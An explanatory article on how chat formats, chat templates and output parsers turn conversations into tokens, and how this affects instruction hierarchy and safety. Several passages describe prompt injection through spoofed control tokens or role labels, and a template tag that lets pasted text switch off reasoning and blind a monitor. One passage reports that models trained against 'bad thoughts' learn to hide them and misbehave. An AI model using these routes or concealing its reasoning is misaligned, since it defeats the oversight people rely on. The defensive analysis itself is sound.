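# Conversation Formats for Language Models: ChatML, Chat Templates, Message APIs and Their Effects on Safety

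## How a conversation becomes a sequence of tokens

A conversation format is a set of rules for turning a conversation into text that a language model can process, and for turning the model's output back into a reply. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude show a person and an assistant exchanging messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text represented by numbers. Special markers in the sequence show where each message starts and who it is from. Model families differ in their markers, the software that places them, and the interfaces developers use to send messages. These differences affect how well a model works. They also affect safety, because developers train models to obey some sources over others, and the markers identify the source.

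### One sequence and no speakers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other small units of text, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has about 151,000 entries, and a token of English text covers three or four characters on average. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each entry in the vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

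Hugging Face runs the largest repository of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Its developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens just as any other language model of this kind does. If the sequence stops at the end of a user's message, with no sign that an answer should follow, the model may write more of the user's message.

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents. Further training, called post-training, then makes it behave like a conversation partner. For a chat model, post-training includes many example conversations, all written in one fixed layout. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, notes that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI has fine-tuned its own on conversations in which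 the model plays a single participant, the assistant.

The layout needs markers that ordinary text won't contain by accident, so it uses control tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. According to an earlier edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the Qwen2.5 models have 22 of them, including two that mark the start and end of a chat turn and two that mark the start and end of a request to use a tool. Inside the model, control tokens are numbers, as all tokens are. Qwen's start-of-turn token is entry 151,644, according to a forum answer on Hugging Face, *How to understand the special tokens?*, and it is special because of how the surrounding software treats it. Training also makes it special, since that number began every turn the model was trained on.

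The role is a label next to the control tokens that identifies whose text a message is. The usual roles are system (standing instructions, normally at the start), developer, user, assistant and tool. Models learn to respond to these labels, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that they also infer who is speaking from a passage's style.

### From messages to tokens and back

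In a short example conversation, an application developer has set the standing instruction "Answer in one sentence," and a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" The model should reply with something like "The capital of Peru is Lima." Four steps take place between the user typing the question and the reply appearing on the screen, and different people control them.

The developer's program sends the instruction and the question to a model API, the interface through which other software uses the model. They go as a list of two messages in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and each message has one field for the role and another for the content. The API's operator defines the structure of this list, called the message schema, and the application developer fills it in. Vendors' schemas are similar but not identical. OpenAI makes the system instruction one message in the list.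 Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a separate top-level field for it, with the option of adding more system messages later. Anthropic's older text interface called the user "Human", and its documentation explains that "human" and "user" are the same role. A role label may not show who wrote a message, because the developer's program sets the label. OpenAI, for example, lets developers send "assistant" messages that no model produced.

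The list then goes to a serving engine, the software that runs the model, such as the widely used vLLM or llama.cpp. The engine passes the messages through a chat template, a small program that converts them into a single text, a step called rendering. Templates are usually written in the templating language Jinja. The maker of an open-weight model normally ships a template with it, but the operator of the server can use a different one. vLLM's *Tool Calling* includes instructions for starting a server with one command-line option that names a template file and another that names a parser for the output.

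Rendering can change a conversation substantially in ways that an application developer can't see from the message list. *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, compares a developer's list of messages with the text that reaches OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which use a format called Harmony. Rendering adds a date, a knowledge cutoff and a setting for how long to reason. It also gives the developer's "system" message the developer role and reserves the actual system message for configuration. Rendering can remove text too. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and vLLM's code for Harmony deletes the steps that precede the most recent final answer before it renders the conversation again. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes a template that searches backwards for the latest real user message to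 decide which reasoning to keep.

What comes out of the template has to match the token markup, the full set of control tokens and role names that the model met in post-training. The best-known markup is ChatML, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and many makers of open-weight models copied. It has one control token to open a turn and one to close it, and the role follows the opening token as an ordinary word. In ChatML the example becomes this sequence:

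| Piece, in order | Kind of token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-turn marker | Control | Chat template |
| The word "system" and a line break | Ordinary | Role field, placed by the template |
| "Answer in one sentence." | Ordinary | Application developer |
| End-of-turn marker and a line break | Control, then ordinary | Chat template |
| Start-of-turn marker | Control | Chat template |
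| The word "user" and a line break | Ordinary | Role field, placed by the template |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | Ordinary | User |
| End-of-turn marker and a line break | Control, then ordinary | Chat template |
| Start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" and a line break | Control, then ordinary | Chat template |
| "The capital of Peru is Lima." | Ordinary | Model |
| End-of-turn marker | Control | Model |

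The template ends by opening an assistant turn, which cues the model to answer. The model then writes its answer and the token that closes the turn, and the serving engine stops generating when it reaches that token.

The model maker controls the markup more firmly than anyone controls the other layers. An operator can swap a template in a minute, but a model that has learned one set of markers will not understand another without more training. However, the characters that spell a control token can also appear in a user's message or a web page. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the twelve characters of the ChatML opening marker can reach a Qwen3 model either as the single control token or as six ordinary ones. The two versions look identical in every log. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, runs on the server and determines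 which version the model gets. OpenAI's original ChatML document, which the GitHub user edwardzjl copied in 2023 as *openai's chat markup language*, already represents control tokens as separate objects and warns that writing everything as one raw string allows injections, much as careless database code does.

In the last step, code called an output parser turns the model's raw output back into a message. For the Peru question, the parser does little more than remove the end-of-turn marker and put the sentence into a record with the assistant role. Parsing is more complicated when the output includes reasoning or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to run a function and return the result. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* gives the example of a gpt-oss model that is asked about the weather in San Francisco. The raw output is one string containing some reasoning, the name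 of a weather function and the city, in that order, separated by control tokens. The parser puts the reasoning in one field and the tool call in another. If parsing fails, the application may never detect the tool call. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that developers use in post-training, describes a parser that returns plain text whenever a tool call is malformed.

Parsers and template processors are ordinary software, with several competing implementations. NVIDIA lets users of its Dynamo serving system switch from its own message processor to vLLM's, and one reason it lists for switching is a template that its own processor does not handle correctly. With a closed model, the vendor renders, tokenizes and parses messages on its own servers, and outsiders mostly cannot inspect these steps.

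### Which layer "the format" means

People use "the format" for any of these layers, so a claim about it may be true of one layer but false of another. For example, two models can share a message schema but use different markup. Hugging Face's guide shows the same list of messages rendered for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both descend from the same base model. Mistral's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message and doesn't label the assistant, while Zephyr's gives each speaker a different marker. The application code differs only in the model's name, yet Hugging Face warns that either model would do drastically worse with the other's markers.

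*Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating training data, lists the chat formats of five popular models, and no two are alike. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, for example, uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead of reserved role markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tests how models react when the same text appears under different roles, records the exact opening and closing markers for every model because "the tool role" is a different string of tokens in each model family.

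Models can also share the same markup but use different templates. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both use ChatML. Suppose the developer in the example leaves out the instruction to answer in one sentence, so that the list holds only the user's question. Qwen2.5's template then adds the system message "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Qwen3's template adds nothing. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) documents that a third ChatML model, Dream-7B, gets the shorter line "You are a helpful assistant". The three models therefore receive different inputs for the same request.

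A proposal to standardize "the format" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which layer to standardize. A common schema would spare application developers from rewriting code without changing any model's markup, while common markup would require model makers to change how they train.

### Authority and attacks

Roles separate speakers and also rank their instructions. OpenAI and other developers train their models on an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from higher-ranked roles override those from lower-ranked ones. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, tool. In one of its examples, the developer has told a model acting as a mathematics tutor to help without giving away answers. When the user begs for the answer, the model should offer a first step instead. The *Model Spec* is stricter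 about tools, giving the text they return no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some.

This assumes that rendering keeps roles intact, which it does not always do. Qwen3's format has no separate turn for tool results, so the template puts them in a user turn, between tags that mark them as a tool's response. If an application developer labels a web page "tool" in the schema, the page and the user's own words both reach the model in user turns, and only the inner tags tell them apart. The developer might wrongly assume that the model receives the page under a lower-ranked role than the user's words.

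Two kinds of attack exploit weaknesses in the hierarchy. A jailbreak is an input, typically written by the user, that gets a model to break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to obey it. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted role.

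Researchers measure both with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends on what counts as success. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of poisoned tool results, Zhan and colleagues count a success when the attacker's tool appears among the tool calls parsed from the model's next output, so a call too garbled to parse would count as a failure. AgentDojo, the other benchmark they use, runs whole tasks and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so rates from the two are not interchangeable.

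### De facto and governed standards

The word "standard" can mean a de facto standard, which many people have copied, or a governed standard, which has a written specification, a known process for changing it, and conformance tests that check whether software follows the specification.

ChatML is a de facto standard. *Chat Templates* (2023), the Hugging Face post that introduced templates, described ChatML as the closest thing to a standard and recommended it for new models. By then OpenAI had stopped documenting changes to ChatML, and the surviving copy of its document opens with a notice that the page is not maintained. Makers of later models have had to extend the format on their own, as Qwen did with its tags for tool calls and reasoning. No organization has the authority to decide whether those tags, or another maker's different ones, are correct ChatML.

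Harmony sits somewhere in between. OpenAI publishes a guide to the format and a library that renders and parses it, with a test suite for the library. But it is one company's format for one series of models, and not every implementation matches the published description. Conformance tests are meant to catch such mismatches before users do. A user report on Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists differences, mostly in tool calls, between the template distributed with gpt-oss and OpenAI's specification.

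## ChatML and the control-token formats that followed it

### Plain-text transcripts

Before 2023, developers building a chatbot usually wrote the conversation as a transcript. Each speaker's text followed a label such as "Human:" or "Assistant:", and the transcript ended with an empty "Assistant:" label for the model to continue from. When OpenAI announced its ChatGPT API in March 2023, it wrote that GPT models had traditionally consumed "unstructured text" (quoted in Keshwani's notes on chat formats).

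Such labels make a weak boundary because anyone can type them. Suppose the user asking about Peru pastes in an old transcript with the line "Assistant: The capital of Peru is Cusco." The model receives the same tokens as if it had given that answer itself. The developer could delete the labels from users' text, but that would damage interviews and play scripts, and it would miss variants such as "AI:". After answering, a model could also continue the transcript by writing "Human:" and making up the user's next question, so developers had their software cut off the output wherever that label appeared, even if it belonged in the answer.

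### ChatML

OpenAI introduced ChatML alongside the new API. Control tokens, rather than words that a user might type, now marked the boundaries between turns. In the document that edwardzjl copied, OpenAI divided every message into a header and contents. The header contained the speaker's role and could include a name, while the contents were text. OpenAI planned to add other metadata and data types later. A developer could show the model a sample translation by putting the English and the French in system messages named "example_user" and "example_assistant", which kept the sample separate from the real conversation.

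OpenAI also wrote that ChatML offered "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections", because labeling the source of each piece of text would let a model distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's and from its own output. This works only if outsiders cannot produce the control tokens and the model treats the roles differently.

Neither condition holds automatically. Typed characters can become a real control token, as the Qwen3 case showed, and *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The system role had little training behind it in March 2023. OpenAI admitted in the ChatML document that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, and that examples from the user influenced them much more. It advised developers to move an instruction into a user message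 if the system message had no effect.

Developers have since trained models far more heavily on roles, but models still distinguish some roles more clearly than others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared what happened inside 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the model's internal representations clearly set the assistant version apart. The difference between user and system was fainter. Switching between those two labels typically changed the model's next-token predictions only about one to three times as much as changing one ordinary word in an earlier sentence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between user and system text shrank by half between the first and last thirds of the message, while the difference between the model's own text and outside text hardly shrank.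 These results measure how a model reads a message. A model that distinguishes user from system text only faintly might still obey the system message when the two conflict, but it has a weaker signal for telling them apart than the labels suggest.

### A format without a maintainer

In *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, published on launch day, Rickard predicted that ChatML and similar products would create lock-in, because models had been easy to swap when they took in and returned plain text. The markup itself did not lock anyone in, since anyone could copy two tokens and a line break, and makers of open-weight models soon did.

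OpenAI documented ChatML for five months. According to Asimov's Addendum, the company announced in August 2023 that it would no longer document changes. It later removed the ChatML file from its Python library. A user of its developer forum, hanchung.lee, asked when an updated version would appear, and Logan Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, replied that there were no plans to publish one. Another participant complained that OpenAI had kept its new tokens secret since the June 2023 models.

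The version in circulation was therefore from March 2023. It covered only text, did not rank instructions and, according to Asimov's Addendum, supported tools and reasoning only partly. Model makers filled the gaps in their own ways. StarChat, an early open chat model, replaced the opening token and role name with a dedicated control token for each role. A Chinese-language blog post on how ChatGPT organizes conversations, *聊聊ChatGPT是如何组织对话的*, argues that this resists injection better than ChatML, whose role names are ordinary words. But a base model has never seen the new tokens, so fine-tuning must teach it what they mean.

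OpenAI meanwhile changed its own format out of public view. The first edition of its *Model Spec*, from May 2024, shows how a message might look to a model when the assistant sends a line of code to a Python tool. The example has separate control tokens for the start of the message, its recipient, its content and the end of the turn. ChatML had no field for a recipient. The application always set the role, while the model could choose the recipient and when to end its turn. The *Model Spec* doesn't explain the tokens further, but the example suggests that open-weight developers were by then extending a format OpenAI no longer used.

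### What each family's markup can express

Not all makers adopted ChatML. The table compares the markup of several widely used families.

| Family | How it marks turns | System instructions | Tool results | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Bracketed instruction tags, written as ordinary text | Between tags inside the first user message | No markup | No markup |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Control tokens around a role name | Own role | Own role, from version 3.1 | No markup |
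| Mistral 7B (2023) | Bracketed instruction tags, written as ordinary text | No markup | No markup | No markup |
| Later Mistral models | Instruction tags as control tokens | Own control tokens, from late 2024 | Own control tokens | Own markers in reasoning models |
| Gemma 1 to 3 (2024–2025) | Control tokens with the roles "user" and "model" | No markup | No markup | No markup |
| Qwen3 (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) | ChatML | Own role | Between tags inside a user turn | Tags inside the assistant turn |
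| gpt-oss (2025) | Harmony | Own roles for system and developer | Own role | Own channel |

Gemma 3's template has no system role. It puts system instructions at the start of the first user message, so in the Peru example "Answer in one sentence." and "What is the capital of Peru?" arrive as one piece of text that a user could have typed. Because nothing in the input separates the two sentences, training cannot teach the model to rank the developer's above the user's. Google added a system role in Gemma 4, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested with messages in all three roles.

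The weakness of plain-text labels persisted after ChatML in Llama 2 and the first Mistral model. Their instruction tags look like control tokens but are ordinary characters, so a user who types one produces the same tokens as the template does.

Reasoning markers can switch reasoning on or off. Qwen3 writes its reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags before it answers. Hugging Face explains that an operator can turn reasoning off by having the template write an empty pair of tags at the start of the assistant's turn. In the Peru example, the reasoning section would then already be closed, and the model would go straight to "The capital of Peru is Lima." The template for QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the same company, always wrote the opening tag, so the model always reasoned. Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also uses think tags.

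The families differ most in how they write tool calls. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving system, Llama 4 writes them as a Python list, Microsoft's Phi-4 writes JSON after the word "functools", and Qwen3.5 uses nested tags that resemble XML. NVIDIA assigns each style its own output parser, and for Kimi K2.5 it tells operators to pair a tool-call parser with a second one for reasoning.

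### Harmony

OpenAI published Harmony on August 5, 2025, together with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained both models on the format and warns that they will not work properly without it. Their tokenizer adds Harmony's tokens to GPT-4o's tokenizer, for a total of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A Harmony message consists of a control token, a header, a second control token, the content and a closing token, in that order. The header always gives the role. In an assistant message it also gives the channel, and it can name a recipient and the content type. Role and channel names are ordinary words, as role names are in ChatML.

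With the reasoning level set to low, the Peru conversation looks like this:

| Header | Content | Closing token |
|---|---|---|
| Role: system | A line identifying the model as ChatGPT, the knowledge cutoff, the current date, "Reasoning: low" and the list of valid channels | End of message |
| Role: developer | The heading "Instructions", then "Answer in one sentence." | End of message |
| Role: user | "What is the capital of Peru?" | End of message |
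| Role: assistant; channel: analysis | A short note that the answer is Lima and must fit in one sentence | End of message |
| Role: assistant; channel: final | "The capital of Peru is Lima." | Return |

The model wrote the last two messages, and the return token signals to the serving engine that the model has finished. If the user asks a second question, the old answer goes back into the sequence with the ordinary end-of-message token in place of the return token. OpenAI's guide originally got this wrong. A user who had followed it reported on Hugging Face that the template was faulty, and an OpenAI employee replied that the guide was mistaken and the company's software library was correct. A third closing token marks a tool call. Another participant in the discussion noticed that the settings distributed with the model omitted this token from the list of tokens that stop generation, so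 the model kept writing after its own tool call.

#### Five roles

Harmony has five roles, and when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The system message contains configuration, and the developer message contains the application's instructions. OpenAI's guide to the format also puts built-in tools in the system message and the application's own functions in the developer message. When a tool returns a result, the header contains the tool's name instead of a role name.

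OpenAI split the top role because three parties may give instructions to the same gpt-oss model. A hosting company runs the model, a developer builds an application on it, and users talk to the application. If there were only one privileged role, the developer's instructions could replace the host's safety rules. The split lets the host set limits in the system message that the developer cannot override, while the developer can still set limits for users. OpenAI trained the models on conflicts between roles, with mixed success. In one test where users tried to get around a system instruction, gpt-oss-120b followed the instruction 78% of the time, compared with 92% for the closed model o4-mini.

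The split can also make it expensive to change the reasoning level during a long conversation. Serving engines reuse earlier computation for a conversation, but only up to the first token that has changed. Harmony puts the reasoning level in the first message, so a developer who changes it late in a 120,000-token conversation forces the engine to process everything again. Asimov's Addendum notes that OpenAI and Anthropic charge as little as a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens.

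#### Channels, recipients and tools

Every assistant message belongs to one of three channels. The final channel carries the answer for the user, and the analysis channel carries the model's reasoning. Calls to a developer's functions normally go in the commentary channel, which may also carry a preamble, a short message telling the user what the model is about to do. An application therefore has to check the header for a recipient to know whether a commentary message is meant for a tool or for the user.

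The model card shows how the San Francisco weather request uses these channels. The model reasons in the analysis channel, then writes a commentary message with the function as recipient and JSON as the content type, and ends with the tool-call token. The software runs the function and adds the result as a tool message addressed to the assistant. The model can then reason further, call another tool or answer. The example contains a mistake, since the developer message defines "get_current_weather" but the model calls "get_weather".

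According to OpenAI's guide, the model usually calls built-in tools, such as web browsing and Python, in the analysis channel as part of its reasoning, though it sometimes calls them in the commentary channel. A log of only the commentary channel would therefore omit most of the model's browsing and code.

Harmony describes functions in a notation borrowed from the programming language TypeScript. A weather function, for example, takes up a few lines, with a comment on its purpose, a required location and an optional temperature unit that has two permitted values. *ChatML vs Harmony* calls this notation more expressive and more compact than the JSON definitions common in other formats.

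The placement of tool definitions may matter more than their format. In *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b a set of coding tools, first defining them in the developer message, as OpenAI's guide instructs, and then in the system message. The model called them reliably only when the definitions were in the system message. With that placement, it called a directory-listing tool in 98.6% of trials involving code exploration, compared with 29.4% when it had no definitions. For a search tool, the rate rose from 3.8% to 58.8%. Mavrin had chosen these tools because the model tried to call them without prompting, which suggests that it had been trained on them. If OpenAI trained the model on them as built-in tools, their definitions would have appeared in the system message during training, and an ordinary developer's functions might work well in the developer message.

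### Reasoning in a separate channel

OpenAI tells developers not to show the analysis channel to users. The guide warns that analysis messages do not meet the same safety standards as final ones. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) gives two reasons: the reasoning may contain harmful material, and it may reveal things the developer meant to keep private, such as the rules in the model's instructions. The model card adds that the reasoning can contain made-up content, and allows developers to show it only after filtering, moderating or summarizing it.

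The lower standard is deliberate. In the model card, OpenAI cites its earlier finding that when training penalizes a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on the reasoning of either gpt-oss model. It wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning for misbehavior and researchers to study how well such monitoring works. Reasoning that hasn't been trained to look acceptable is more useful for monitoring but less suitable for users, and a separate channel lets software send it to a monitor without showing it to users.

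Tags inside a message, such as Qwen3's, also allow this, provided the parser finds them. Harmony puts the separation in the message header, which the software already reads to identify the speaker. In either case the model writes the label, so the boundary is only as reliable as the model's training. A model could put something revealing in its final answer or leave its real reasons out of the analysis. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents current models' difficulty in shaping their reasoning at will as reassuring, but it treats monitoring as one layer of defense alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review.

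A monitor also has to read or save the model's reasoning when the model produces it, because serving software deletes the reasoning behind earlier answers from the conversation the model sees on later turns. If the model's latest message is a tool call, the software should keep all the reasoning since the last final answer, because the model needs it to continue the task. vLLM implemented the deletion itself because OpenAI's library handled only conversations whose last assistant message was a final answer.

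### Which vendors publish their markup

Makers of open-weight models have little choice but to disclose their formats, because people need to know a model's markup to run it. OpenAI publishes Harmony for its open-weight gpt-oss models but no equivalent for the closed GPT models behind ChatGPT. In late August 2026, OpenAI's *Cookbook*, its index of developer guides, still listed the Harmony guide under open models and had no guide to the markup of the closed ones. Asimov's Addendum reported soon after the gpt-oss release in 2025 that Anthropic and other leading developers did not disclose their formats either.

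Outsiders can work out some of what vendors leave unpublished. Asimov's Addendum considers Harmony very similar to the format of OpenAI's closed models, partly because OpenAI designed Harmony to mimic its Responses API, which developers use to access those models. It also tested whether o1 and o4-mini place the reasoning level at the start of the sequence, as gpt-oss does. Changing the level stopped the engine from reusing any earlier computation, as would be expected if the level came first. A test like this can locate one setting, but it cannot recover the control tokens or show what other text the vendor adds.

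## Chat templates: formatting programs shipped with the model

Even when a model's markup is public, everyone who runs the model has to reproduce it exactly. In October 2023 Hugging Face described how haphazard this was. Users looked for the format in the model card, the page that describes a model, and wrote their own formatting code, but some cards did not give the format. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open-weight models, had built-in formatting code, but it applied to whole classes of models, so every Llama model got the same format even if its developer had retrained it on a different one.

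Hugging Face called using the wrong format "a silent error". The software reports no problem and the model still answers, but its answers are much worse because the input no longer resembles its training data. Users can't tell from the output that the format is the cause.

Hugging Face's solution was to ship each model with a formatting program, a chat template written in Jinja. It stores the template with the tokenizer, which users already download with the model. One function in Transformers can then format a conversation for any model that has a template. Hugging Face had considered a simpler system, in which model makers would specify only the text before and after each role's messages, but several models would have needed workarounds. A program can handle unusual layouts, such as Llama 2's system instruction inside the first user message, but it can also contain bugs. Two of the three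 sample templates in the launch post open an "if" block and never close it, which is a syntax error in Jinja.

### A short template, line by line

Web developers commonly use Jinja to generate pages. A Jinja template is ordinary text containing commands that print values or control loops and conditions. The template for Qwen2, which Hugging Face reproduces in its TRL documentation, uses only one loop and two conditions. Suppose the message list contains the question about Peru and no system instruction.

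| Part of the template | What it does | Text it adds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `for message in messages` | Repeats the next two parts for every message in the list | None |
| `if loop.first and messages[0]['role'] != 'system'` | On the first pass, prints a default system turn if the list does not start with a system message | A system turn with "You are a helpful assistant." |
| A print command that joins the start marker, `message['role']`, a line break, `message['content']`, the end marker and a line break | Prints one complete turn | A user turn with "What is the capital of Peru?" |
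| `endfor` | Goes back for the next message, if there is one | None |
| `if add_generation_prompt` | Opens an assistant turn if the calling software asks for one | The start marker, the word "assistant" and a line break |

The text from the last part is called the generation prompt. It is optional because developers also use templates to prepare training conversations, which already contain the assistant's answers.

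The template copies the role into the text without checking it. If a program mislabels a message "assitant", the template raises no error and produces a turn with a role that never appeared in the model's training data. The template also copies the content unchecked, so a marker typed by a user reaches the tokenizer.

### What Qwen3's template does

Qwen3's template, released in April 2025, uses the same markers but has much more conditional logic. If a request includes tool definitions, the template adds them to the system turn, with instructions for formatting a call. In the Peru example, "Answer in one sentence." would become the first line of a longer system turn, most of which the application developer did not write.

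The template must also include any tool calls from earlier in the conversation. Applications supply a call's arguments either as structured data or as a string that already contains JSON. Hugging Face explains that older templates converted both to JSON, so a string could end up with a second layer of quotation marks and backslashes. Qwen3's template checks the type first and leaves strings unchanged. It also uses a condition to add the empty think tags that turn reasoning off.

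The most complicated part of the template searches backward for the latest user message that is not a tool result. The template removes the reasoning from assistant messages before that point and keeps it in later ones, so the model can still use its plan during a series of tool calls.

This makes the rendering of one message depend on the messages after it. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* gives an example in which a user asks for 2 times 3 and Qwen3 calls a multiplication tool without reasoning first. While the call is the last message, the template puts an empty pair of think tags in front of it. Once the application adds the tool's answer, 6, the call is no longer last and the tags disappear. The model therefore continues from a slightly different record of its own turn, and the serving engine can't reuse its earlier computation past the place where the tags were.

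For reinforcement learning with tools, TRL requires that adding a tool result leave earlier messages unchanged. It therefore replaces Qwen3's template with a patched one that always includes the think tags and any reasoning. If a developer then serves the model with the original template, the model receives conversations in a different format from the one used in training.

According to nrrso's *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, Qwen later changed its approach and trained version 3.8 with past reasoning left in place, and the official template now keeps that reasoning by default. The template also controls how long the model reasons by adding a plain English instruction to the system turn, so an application developer who changes the reasoning effort setting in the API is in effect editing the prompt. The instruction for the low setting begins, "Reasoning effort is set to low. Keep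 your thinking brief and focused".

### How rendering fails silently

Many models expect one special token at the start of the sequence. Some templates include this token, and the tokenizer may then add a second one. The duplicate isn't visible in the rendered text because the tokenizer adds it only when converting the text to tokens. The documentation for *Crate hf_chat_template*, a Rust library that renders templates, tells developers to stop the tokenizer from adding the token if the template already includes it.

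A missing generation prompt is just as easy to overlook. Hugging Face's example of the Qwen2 template omits it, so the text ends after the user's closed turn without cueing the model to answer. In Qwen 3.8, the generation prompt also contains the opening think tag, so omitting the prompt also removes the cue to reason.

Templates can also drop system text. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, examined a small model built for tool use. The model's template normally inserts a long default instruction in Chinese, telling the model it is an expert at calling tools. If the application supplies any system message, even "You are an assistant with MCP tools", the template omits the default, and output with several tool calls becomes malformed. Supplying the default text explicitly does not help, because the template then adds two line breaks after it. Halloran concludes that the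 developers trained tool calling only on text with the automatic default. That explanation fits the behavior, but Halloran does not say how often the calls failed.

#### One template, several versions of Jinja

Transformers runs templates with the original Python version of Jinja. Engines written in other languages use their own versions, which often leave out features. Hugging Face's *Jinja* is a minimal JavaScript version for chat templates. *minja.hpp*, written in C++, includes only the features that actual chat templates need, and developers use it at their own risk, according to its documentation. llama.cpp used Minja before its developers wrote their own engine, initially based on the JavaScript version. A Rust library aims to reproduce the output of the Python version.

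Template authors mostly test against Python, so developers of other implementations usually discover a missing feature when a new model needs it. In February 2026, *UPSTREAM PR #19239* (loci-dev, 2026) reported that tool calling for Qwen3-Coder had broken in llama.cpp because it lacked a test for whether a value is in a list. Two months later, llama.cpp's developers added string repetition and other features for a single model, Reka Edge.

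Those failures stop the program, but others change the text without stopping it. Guigand's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8* (2026) describes a bug in Minja's text replacement that deletes a whole message if the text to be replaced comes at the very start. Versions may also write non-English characters in tool definitions differently, either as the characters themselves or as numeric codes, which produces different tokens. When a template inserts today's date, Python uses the local time zone, while the Rust library also has a clock set to universal time, so two servers could give a model different dates at the same moment.

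*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to tool errors, found that serving engines can turn identical messages into prompts of different lengths. SGLang's prompt for the first request was 364 tokens longer than the other engines' for Llama-3.1-8B and 280 tokens longer for Qwen3-32B. These differences are far larger than a duplicated start token or a few line breaks would produce.

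### Bugs in released templates and their repairs

Model makers also ship templates with bugs. Qwen 3.8's official template crashes when an application supplies tool arguments as a JSON string, as most software built for OpenAI's API does. Qwen3's earlier template handled these strings correctly, a feature Hugging Face praised in 2025. Qwen 3.8's template also lacks the developer role, which nrrso says OpenAI's coding agent Codex needs.

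Official templates sometimes contradict their maker's advice or increase errors. Google's prompting guide for Gemma 4 recommends keeping the model's reasoning between tool calls, but the released templates discard it. In a discussion on llama.cpp's *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (2026), a developer reported that one Gemma 4 model occasionally stopped partway through a task. The developer recommended an alternative template that keeps the reasoning. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), which studies lost tool calls, found that the officially recommended template for making several calls at once with Mistral raised the error rate from 2% to 42%.

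TRL now has training versions of the templates for 19 model families. Most of the changes only mark which text the assistant wrote, so that training can focus on it. A few fix bugs, such as a crash in DeepSeek-V3's original template when tool arguments are in the format that Transformers documents.

Volunteers also publish corrected templates, and several for Qwen were circulating in 2026. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template* lists 25 fixes to the official version. Guigand's template covers three generations of Qwen models and has 101 automated tests. However, one user reported in *Breaks claude code* that it made tool calling fail entirely in Anthropic's coding agent.

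Guigand and nrrso, who each repaired the template, disagree about what a template should do. Guigand's version inserts a warning into the conversation when a tool appears to have failed, and a more urgent one if the next call also fails. nrrso objects that a harmless result such as "error: 0" can trigger the warning, and that the model never saw such warnings in training. Guigand has since narrowed the conditions that trigger it. nrrso's version keeps Qwen's wording but adds rules, including one to prefer tools over answering from memory, so it also departs from the training format. nrrso keeps Qwen's default reasoning setting of "xhigh", while Guigand uses "medium" because the model could spend its whole token budget on reasoning and never answer.

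These choices can affect safety. Guigand's template lets a user turn reasoning off by typing a tag in a message, then deletes the tag before the model sees it. A pasted document containing the tag could also turn reasoning off, leaving nothing to check for a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning. Anyone who installs a repaired template lets a stranger's program rewrite every conversation, and an attacker could distribute a malicious template in the same way.

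### Reading the model's output

Chat templates format only the model's input. To parse the output, developers have mostly written separate code for each model and each serving engine. By December 2025, llama.cpp alone had about 25 improvised parsers, according to ochafik (2025), in *[WIP] tool-call*, who said that they were difficult to maintain and that many of their bugs were hard to reproduce.

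The parser has to match the template as well as the model. Qwen 3.8's generation prompt already contains the opening think tag, so the model's output starts inside the reasoning block. A parser that looks for an opening tag would treat the reasoning as part of the answer, so vLLM operators have to choose a reasoning parser that works without one. Qwen 3.8's tool calls also don't mark whether an argument is text or a number, so the tool-call parser looks up the type in the tool's definition. If the definition is vague about types, every argument arrives as text.

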